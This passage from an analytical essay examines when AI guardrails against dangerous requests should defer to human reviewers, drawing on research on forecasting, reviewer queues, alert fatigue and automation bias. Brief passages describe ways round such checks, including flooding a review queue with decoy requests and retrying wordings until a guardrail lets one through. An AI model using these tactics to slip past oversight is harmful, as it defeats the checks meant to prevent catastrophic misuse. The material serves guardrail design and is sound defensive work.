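For suicide, clinical judgment was only marginally better than chance in a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) cited by Jafari and colleagues. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) pooled eight studies of 22,499 patients whose clinicians had classified them without using a formal tool. The clinicians had rated as high risk only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves, and 15% of those who did not.

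With those rates and the prices from the earlier cost example, no request is worth reviewing, because review is cheaper than allowing a request only if the probability of harm is above about 11 in a million, and cheaper than blocking it only if the probability is below about 9 in a million. A company that won't block so many customers could still benefit from review. If it would otherwise allow the virology question, at an expected cost of $30,000, even this reviewer would reduce that to about $20,700.

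Structured tools miss fewer people but raise many false alarms. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled results for 24,827 people. The tools for predicting violence identified 92% of those who went on to be violent, but also flagged 64% of those who did not. A check with these rates would flag about 640 of the 1,000 escalated requests in the earlier queue, and five or six of those flagged would be harmful.

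Formulas usually predict more accurately than clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the clinicians in at most 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which casts some doubt on the idea that a reviewer only needs more context.

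The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this debate in the 1950s, described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose it predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he nearly always does. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely ignore the prediction. Similarly, an investigator reviewing a flagged conversation might call the laboratory that the user claims to work for and learn that no such person works there. That one fact can matter more than the whole conversation. But reviewers may also treat unimportant details as decisive, which would help explain why formulas usually predict better than experts.

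These studies do not show that a guardrail judges intentions better than a person. The winning formulas were fitted to data on many people whose later behaviour was known, and no company has comparable records of users who did or did not start an outbreak. For common harms such as fraud, a trained model could plausibly have the same advantage. For outbreaks, any judgment from the text alone is a guess, whether it comes from the guardrail or the investigator, and the investigator's main advantage is being able to gather more information. Some cases will still depend on an impression of the person, as when OpenAI's staff had to assess a user who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

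### Estimating the odds of an unprecedented event

The probability of harm from the virology question also depends on how often an attacker with the right information would succeed. No one has a record of such attacks, so researchers ask people to estimate the success rate.

The largest test of such estimates began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters assessed threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the original report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

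By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, all of them about shorter-term developments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

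Domain experts anticipated AI progress better than superforecasters did, though still not well. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

People's accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, so a superforecaster's record gives little reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate of extinction risk to the 3% one.

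Outcomes will not settle such disagreements soon. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. Each year without an outbreak favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03, so it would take about 110 such years in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. A year with an outbreak would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the outbreak.

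Estimates of biological risk vary widely even within one survey. Before learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together and the median fell slightly, but this doesn't show whether the estimates became more accurate.

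*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of different people, found the same baseline. The 2025 study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey.

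Experts and superforecasters do not always differ much. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI with certain abilities could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty. Because they all reviewed the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started independently.

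AI experts have given much higher figures for a broader set of catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds and let them revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to institutions such as democracy. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. Their estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

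Some arithmetic shows why these numbers need care. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 89\%.$$

The risks overlap heavily, since an AI-designed weapon, for example, could fall under several headings, so the experts' ratings do not imply a total near 89%. But it is unclear how many experts thought about the total while rating each risk. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an obstacle to detailed risk models.

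This uncertainty is large enough to change what happens to a request. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who misses 10% of harmful requests, review is the best choice when the probability of harm is between 2.8 and 75 in a million. The top of that range is only about 27 times the bottom, so if reviewers' estimates of an attacker's chance of success differ 200-fold, one could allow a request outright while another blocks it, even though they agree about the science and the user.

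### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its main test, which includes questions about economic data, stock prices and events on prediction markets. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a live forecasting competition. In the newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

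Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their accuracy. An AI system can also do well by copying market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. However, Wilson's comparison used a current human team, and its result was nearly even.

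It is unclear whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about rare harms. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers it an open question how quickly accuracy falls on less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts of how an election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A guardrail that compares releasing an answer with withholding it has to answer a conditional question for every request.

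*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also tend to pull their forecasts towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% might get 60%. On the log-odds scale, that forecast is less than a quarter as far from 50% as it should be. If a model shrank a true probability of one in a million by the same proportion, it would report almost 4%. Real models may not shrink extreme forecasts this much, but even far less shrinkage would fill the review queue with harmless requests. Alur and colleagues corrected the bias statistically, but a similar correction for outbreaks would have to be fitted to known outcomes.

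### When a person and a model do better together

A weaker judge can still improve a stronger one if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a model's estimates are off by a standard deviation of 10 points and an expert's by 12. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the error of the average of the two has a standard deviation of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10^2+12^2+2\rho\,(10)(12)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is about 9.5 points, which is better than the model alone. At 0.9 it is about 10.7, so including the expert makes the estimate worse. Alur and colleagues found a real case in which a weaker partner helped. Their forecasting system was less accurate than prediction market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

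Most combinations of people and AI have done worse than this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured a person, an AI system and the two together. On average, the combination beat the person alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising bird species, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who know the subject better can also tell when to trust the AI.

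In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer before deciding, so the losses partly reflect how people respond to a machine's advice. A guardrail that defers could hand over a case without showing its verdict, but very few of the experiments divided the work this way. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against having a reviewer check every AI decision than against sending selected cases to someone who knows more.

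Experts may still judge unfamiliar ideas better than models do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the labels of experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The researchers had an advantage, because the correct answer was whatever their colleagues preferred. The test also used only pairs that a researcher had given clearly different scores with strong confidence. With so few pairs, the best model's score is only slightly better than guessing could produce.

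Before any discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%, close to a coin toss. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, it rose to 68% for the judgments they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements came from different views about which techniques would work, and others from misreading the proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* said the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which the reader thought was too short to form a considered opinion. For a company with a difficult biology request, a second reviewer and a short conversation could catch a misreading with little effort.

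Experts are most likely to help rate content when they know something the model could not have learned, such as an unpublished result or a failed experiment in their own laboratory. They may also be harder to fool. An attacker can try thousands of wordings on a guardrail until one gets through, and a string of characters that confuses a classifier will not mislead a virologist. But if the danger comes from published science and the reviewer sees only the text, a strong model may well judge it better.

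When intent is uncertain, the case for deferring to people depends on what they can find out. An organisation may also want a person to decide whether to refuse a scientist or report a user to the police, because a person can hear an appeal, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. These are good reasons to involve someone, but they don't make the judgment more accurate.

A virologist deciding one request has not been shown to estimate the odds of an outbreak better than a superforecaster or a model. In the existential-risk tournament, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, at least on questions with known answers. A company could therefore use many forecasters to set a range for the outbreak risk in advance, and let the virologist concentrate on what this particular answer would add to that risk.

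## How many cases can reviewers take?

Suppose an AI service receives 100 million requests a day, and ten of them are dangerous (these numbers are invented too). Its guardrail flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones for review. Reviewers then receive nine dangerous requests a day and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one case in 11,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who judges 100 cases in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each, and the company needs 1,000 reviewers. Each would see a dangerous request about once in 111 working days.

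The odds that a request is dangerous give the same result. A flag multiplies them by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{0.9}{0.001}\approx\frac{1}{11{,}000}.$$

Although a flagged request is 900 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, almost all the cases reviewers see are false alarms. Catching the tenth dangerous request would add only one case to the day's work, so only a lower false-alarm rate can shorten the queue much.

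At $20 a review, the queue costs $2 million a day, or about $220,000 for each dangerous request in it. That is cheap if each of those requests would otherwise do $10 million of damage, but 1,000 virologists are hard to find at any salary. A company with 50 reviewers can handle 5,000 cases a day, so its false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.005%. A stricter cutoff on the same scores would achieve this but also let more dangerous requests through, perhaps three of the ten instead of one.

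Social media companies have for years had more posts than their reviewers can check. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month. If each reviewer judged 100 posts every working day, they could review about one post in 1,900.

### Staffing sets the cutoff

The cost-based rule sends a case to review whenever review saves more than it costs. A company with too few reviewers has to rank cases by how much each review would reduce expected loss and send only the top ones. The fallible expert from the earlier example misses 10% of harmful requests. If the company allows every request that nobody reviews, having this expert review a request with harm probability *p* saves about $9,000,000*p* − $25. If there is capacity for 5,000 reviews and the 5,000th case in the ranking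 has a harm probability of 0.1%, reviewing it saves about $9,000. The guardrail allows the 5,001st case, even though reviewing it would save nearly as much.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule under fixed workloads gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a constant for each decision-maker. This constant, called a shadow price, is higher for decision-makers in greater demand. With one model and one expert, the expert gets the cases where their advantage over the model is largest, until their share is full.

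In the example, the shadow price of a review is about $9,000, so a 51st reviewer, who could take another 100 cases, would save close to $900,000 a day. A company that doesn't hire that person must doubt its harm probabilities or its damage estimate, or be unable to find anyone qualified.

The rule still works when one person is better at everything. Suppose a specialist catches 99% of harmful requests about both viruses and fermentation, and a generalist catches 95% of those about viruses and 60% of those about fermentation. If each topic makes up half the queue, harmful requests are equally common in both, and each reviewer can take half, the specialist should take fermentation. The pair then misses 3% of the harmful requests. Giving the virus requests to the specialist, who is better at them, would raise that to about 20%.

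Wu and colleagues estimate the shadow prices while the system runs. Each decision-maker has a counter that rises with every case they receive and falls at a steady rate that matches their target share. The system subtracts a multiple of this counter from the decision-maker's expected accuracy. Learning who is good at what requires finding out whether each decision was right, but a company rarely finds out whether it was right to allow a request.

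Ranking is already common in child safety. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, Google's Content Safety API assigns images and videos a priority for review. But when capacity sets the cutoff, whether a request gets reviewed depends on what else arrives that day. The virology question might be reviewed on a quiet Sunday but pass without review the day after a news story about bird flu. An attacker could exploit this by submitting 5,000 harmless requests that look more alarming than the real one. Limiting how many places in the queue one account can take would make this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still try it.

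### Waiting for a reviewer

Even a team with enough reviewers for the average day will have a queue, because cases arrive in clumps and nobody can save an idle hour for later. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in order, and both the arrivals and the review times are random. If ρ is the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up, the average wait before a review starts is

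$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\text{average review time}.$$

| Load | Average wait, in review times | Wait if a review takes 4.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 19 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours |

When a reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, sending enough cases to raise the load from 80% to 95% makes the average wait almost five times as long.

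Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue. With 50 interchangeable reviewers at 95% load, the average wait is about a quarter of a review time, or just over a minute, because someone is nearly always about to finish. Matching cases to specialists gives up part of this advantage. If only one reviewer can judge questions about nerve agents, those questions wait as long as the table suggests.

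If cases arrive faster than people can review them, the wait keeps growing. A team of 50 that received all 100,000 cases would fall behind by 95,000 a day, and after a week its backlog would be more than four months' work.

While a case waits for review, the guardrail must either allow the request or hold it. Allowing requests gives up the chance to prevent harm, while holding them makes thousands of harmless users wait. Suppose the wait costs $5 per user in lost patience. If each harmful request causes a loss of $10 million, holding is cheaper than allowing whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 2 million, which includes every case that would go to a reviewer under the earlier cost calculations. After several hours, though, most users will have left, so holding a request has nearly the same effect as blocking it.

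A third option is to refuse at once and review only the cases that users appeal. If a tenth of users appealed, 5,000 cases would fall to 500, which five reviewers could handle. The workload would fall because harmless users give up, and attackers may be more persistent than students. The guardrail could also immediately give a general answer, which would probably satisfy most people who ask the virology question, and hold back only the details.

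### A congested queue of posts

Lykouris and Weng worked out when a case is worth sending to reviewers who already have a backlog. In their model, a platform keeps or removes each new post at once, based on what it knows about posts of that type. It also decides whether to send the post for review and, when a reviewer becomes free, which post to take next. The reviewer reverses the first decision if it was wrong. Until then, a wrong decision does harm in every period, whether the platform kept a harmful post or removed a harmless one.

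Let *c* be a post's harm per period, which is negative if the post is beneficial. Without a review, the platform makes whichever decision has the smaller expected loss:

$$r=\min\big(E[\max(c,0)],\;E[\max(-c,0)]\big).$$

The first term is the loss from keeping posts of this type, and the second is the loss from removing them. If posts of this type attract readers for ℓ periods, skipping the review loses *r*ℓ on average. The platform sends a post for review when

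$$\beta\, r\,\ell \geq Q,$$

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a constant weight. A longer queue therefore raises the bar automatically.

Reviewers can get very different cases under this rule than under a pair of fixed cutoffs. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good. Their average harm is zero, so they look borderline, but deciding without a review loses an average of only 0.05 units per period. Now suppose 99% of posts of a second type do one unit of good and 1% do 50 units of harm. These posts are clearly worth keeping on average, but doing so without a review loses 0.5 units per period, ten times as much. A guardrail against catastrophes deals mostly with requests of the second type, which are nearly all harmless but include a rare terrible one.

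Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods with two types of posts and a team that repeatedly shrank from nine reviewers to two. Even the full team could review only about three quarters of the new posts. Their rule stayed close to a theoretical benchmark with the same number of reviewers. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one based on the expected numbers of posts and reviewers in each period. These rules' excess losses generally grew in proportion to how long the posts stayed up.

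A dangerous chatbot answer fits the model less well, because it may do all its damage as soon as the user has a copy. The model makes sense here only if the guardrail blocks or holds the answer before review. The loss that builds up during the wait then falls on harmless users, who get no benefit from a review that comes too late.

### Learning only from reviewed cases

Reviewers' rulings also train the guardrail, which selects the cases they rule on. If it stops sending them some type of request, it gets no new rulings to learn from for that type.

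Lykouris and Weng showed how badly this can go in a second simulation. Half the posts of one type were harmful, and so were 95% of the posts of another type, which began to arrive later. They used a standard learning method that assumes reviews of little-known types are as valuable as the data allow. Reviewers still never looked at a post of the second type, because they always worked on the type with more posts waiting, which was always the first. The system therefore kept its initial estimate that posts of the second type did no harm on average, and continued to misjudge them.

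Their remedy reserves one place at the front of the queue for posts reviewed mainly to teach the system. A post qualifies if the data cannot yet show whether its type is harmful on average. With this change, the system learned early that the second type was harmful. The downside is small because only one such post can be waiting at a time.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied the same problem for a language model that answers questions. Each answer has a confidence level *j*, and *h<sub>j</sub>* is the share of answers at that level that are right. If a wrong answer costs *c<sub>e</sub>* and *b* cases are already waiting, the system should defer when

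$$c_e(1-h_j) > M(b).$$

The left side is the expected loss from giving the model's answer. *M*(*b*) is the marginal cost of a review, which includes the expert's fee, the longer wait for later cases, and the risk that the extra case takes the last place in the queue just before a more doubtful one arrives.

In the tests, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03. A question arrived in every round, but the experts finished a case in only 35% of rounds. For the final round, the formula gives these cutoffs:

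| Cases waiting | Defer if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | never |

The last row would be dangerous in a guardrail because this system gives the model's answer when the queue is full, even if that answer is doubtful. A guardrail with a full queue should refuse, because otherwise attackers will wait until the reviewers are busy.

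The system starts without the accuracies *h<sub>j</sub>* and can estimate them only from answers it has deferred. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right 60% of the time. The first three that experts check have a 22% chance of all being right. Using only these results, the system would estimate an accuracy of 100%, stop deferring answers at that level and never get the data needed to correct its estimate.

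Saketos and colleagues avoid this by starting with a pessimistic estimate. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, beginning at zero. Over 100,000 questions, if all *n* reviewed answers at a level have been right, the estimate is about *e*<sup>−14/*n*</sup>. That is 1% after three reviews and 70% after 39, and 70% is just enough to stop deferring when the queue is empty.

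For rare catastrophes, the pessimistic phase may never end. Showing at that confidence level that a guardrail gets fewer than one decision in a million wrong would take at least 14 million correct decisions in a row. Fifty reviewers who did nothing else would need more than seven years to review that many.

Tests of the algorithm used school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, with small language models that answered each question 20 times. The confidence level was the number of answers that agreed. On the mathematics questions, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy, and a simple rule that used it without adjustment did about as well as the learning algorithm. On the medical questions, agreement was nearly useless: even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. The simple rule's excess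 loss on those questions was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning version. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered immediately, but generally helped by a wide margin when cases piled up.

Both pairs of decisions about what to send and what to learn assume that the experts are always right. Lykouris and Weng's reviewers see a post's exact harm, and Saketos and colleagues' experts always give the correct answer. If a guardrail's reviewer missed a dangerous request, the request would go through, and the system would record it as harmless and become less likely to send similar requests for review.

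A company could also have reviewers check a random sample of the requests that the guardrail allowed. This works well for common harms such as spam. In the opening example, however, the guardrail misses one dangerous request in 100 million, so a reviewer who checked 100 random requests a day would find one about every 2,700 years.

### How workload affects the reviewers

The staffing arithmetic assumed that reviewers give their hundredth case the same attention as their first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day had 50. One incident proves little, but 100 cases a day is twice that typical workload. At 50 a day, the company in the opening example would need 2,000 reviewers.

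A higher quota can reduce the number of dangerous requests that reviewers catch. Suppose the 5,000 riskiest cases contain seven dangerous requests and the next 5,000 contain one. If fifty reviewers take the 5,000 riskiest cases, 100 each, and catch 90% of the dangerous requests, they stop about six of the seven. If they take all 10,000, 200 each, and their catch rate falls to 60%, they stop about five of the eight.

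One response is to give each reviewer a separate workload limit. Saketos and colleagues describe earlier work by Alves and colleagues (2024) that assigns cases to several experts within such limits, using advance estimates of each expert's errors. The limits stop the system from sending every hard case to its best reviewer, but they don't account for any drop in that reviewer's accuracy before the limit is reached.

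Zhang and colleagues use a deferral rule that accounts for how many cases an expert has already judged. Their simulated experts become more accurate as they warm up, then less accurate as they tire. One starts at 90% accuracy, soon reaches 100% and later falls towards 70%. Once an expert has passed the peak, each deferral makes the next one slightly less useful, so the system learns to defer the cases where the expert will help most. It can also keep the share of cases sent to experts between a minimum and a maximum.

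On four image datasets, this method was more accurate than existing ones at the same coverage, and it worked for simulated experts with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. Mou and colleagues' method detects a drop in accuracy, while this one predicts the drop from the workload. That suits a guardrail better because almost nobody can measure a reviewer's accuracy on rare dangers. But Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the fatigue curves from psychology and simulated every answer. Their simulated experts also never recover during a session, so the experiments can't show how much a break would help.

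Hospitals have longer experience with excessive alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts about their prescriptions. Many of those overrides were probably right, because clinicians should override an alert about a drug combination known to be harmless. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence that volume matters. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats. A guardrail's queue would be full of repeats, since ambiguous requests such as the virology question keep coming back.

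AI agents that write software often ask their users for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably fine, but users who approved out of habit could produce the same rate, so it doesn't show that anyone is checking the requests. Anthropic responded by letting classifiers make many of these decisions, which leaves people with fewer to consider.

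### Fewer false alarms

The most direct way to free up reviewers' time is to use a better detector. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material in images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive images. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

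Halving the number of flags can cut the wait by much more than half. If a single reviewer had been working at 95% load, 48% fewer cases would reduce the load to about 49%, and the average wait would fall from 19 review times to one. The company could use the spare time for more careful reviews, or lower the cutoff and catch abuse it had been missing. Fewer false alarms also mean investigators look at fewer disturbing images unnecessarily.

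For the company in the opening example, the same improvement would reduce 100,000 cases a day to 52,000, of which about one in 5,800 would be dangerous. Its 50 reviewers can handle only 5,000 a day, so the company would need five such improvements in a row.

Child abuse images are also far more common than attempts to start an outbreak, and much easier to confirm. Newsroom America reports that at one early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Unlike the designers of a guardrail against outbreaks, OpenAI could also train and test its classifier on past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that collects reports of such material.

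Detectors can look far better in tests than in use. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, can be very different on real traffic. If half the requests in a test set were dangerous, 99.9% of the flags from the detector in the opening example would be right, but on the service's traffic fewer than 0.01% would be. A company that planned its review team from the test result would expect about nine cases a day and receive 100,000.

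ROOST, which makes free safety software, says organisations can get the classifier only if they have a way to review and report what it flags. The same condition makes sense for a guardrail, since flagged cases pile up if nobody reviews them.

Some cases need no new judgment. OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching, in which software compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A guardrail could similarly reuse earlier rulings when the uncertainty was about the science, but not when it was about the user.

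A stronger, more expensive model could also check the flagged cases before the reviewers see them. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the dangerous requests, the 50 reviewers would receive about 5,000 cases a day, including eight of the ten dangerous requests. They would receive fewer of the dangerous requests if the two models tend to miss the same ones.

A shorter queue can also hide a change in who gets protected. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the new classifier's main signal detected about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups reported. They credit OpenAI with publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers release no comparable figures. A guardrail for dangerous requests could have a similar gap between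 subjects. If it caught more attacks involving viruses and fewer involving nerve agents, the total could stay the same while the nerve agent experts saw fewer of the cases they were there to judge.

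## Does a reviewer still judge independently after the machine has spoken?

A virologist who finds the virology question in the review queue already knows that the guardrail did not let it through. The screen may also show a harm probability, a highlighted sentence or a suggested verdict. This information can inform the virologist's judgment, but it can also replace it, in which case the company is paying for a review that only repeats the guardrail's opinion. The tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias.

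### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because no alert pointed it out. A reviewer who approves a dangerous request because the screen labels it "probably educational" makes an error of commission. A reviewer who never reads the worst sentence in a long conversation, because the guardrail highlighted a milder one earlier, makes an error of omission.

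Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that people in a simulated flight task monitored better without a computer aid than with one that was very reliable but not perfect. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a matching experiment in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six events in 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

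For another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students followed it 3.9 times out of six on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

Even so, the aid raised the average from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100. An aid can improve overall accuracy while causing errors that almost nobody would make without it. That may be acceptable when the mistakes are routine, but a guardrail against outbreaks exists to catch the few events where a single miss is intolerable.

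### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's judgment takes effort, which seems wasted when the machine is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. People may also overlook signs of an error or regard the machine's judgment as better than their own.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer with 100 cases a day and under five minutes for each is in much the same position.

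Trust also grows as a machine proves reliable. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. Either would lower the rejection rate. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, although each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. A company whose reviewers overrule its guardrail less every year would face the same uncertainty, with no mortality figures to help resolve it.

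A third cause is shared responsibility. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 students, but something similar could happen in a review team. The guardrail's designers may count on the reviewer to catch its mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that anything really dangerous would have scored higher.

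### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the most experiments on professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 suggestions were wrong.

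| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared these cases with ones where the suggestion was right, not with unaided reading, so it overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if correct ones improved accuracy.

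Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the AI had marked a false aneurysm, they rated only 7 of 30 as unremarkable. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both without AI and with its false mark.

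A person who agrees with a wrong machine might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement by itself doesn't show automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) checks for this by comparing each pathologist's diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 12 did a right answer change to a wrong one, while the AI's help corrected 477 wrong answers. In a different pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), this change from right to wrong occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there were few cases to compare. It may have made the resulting errors worse.

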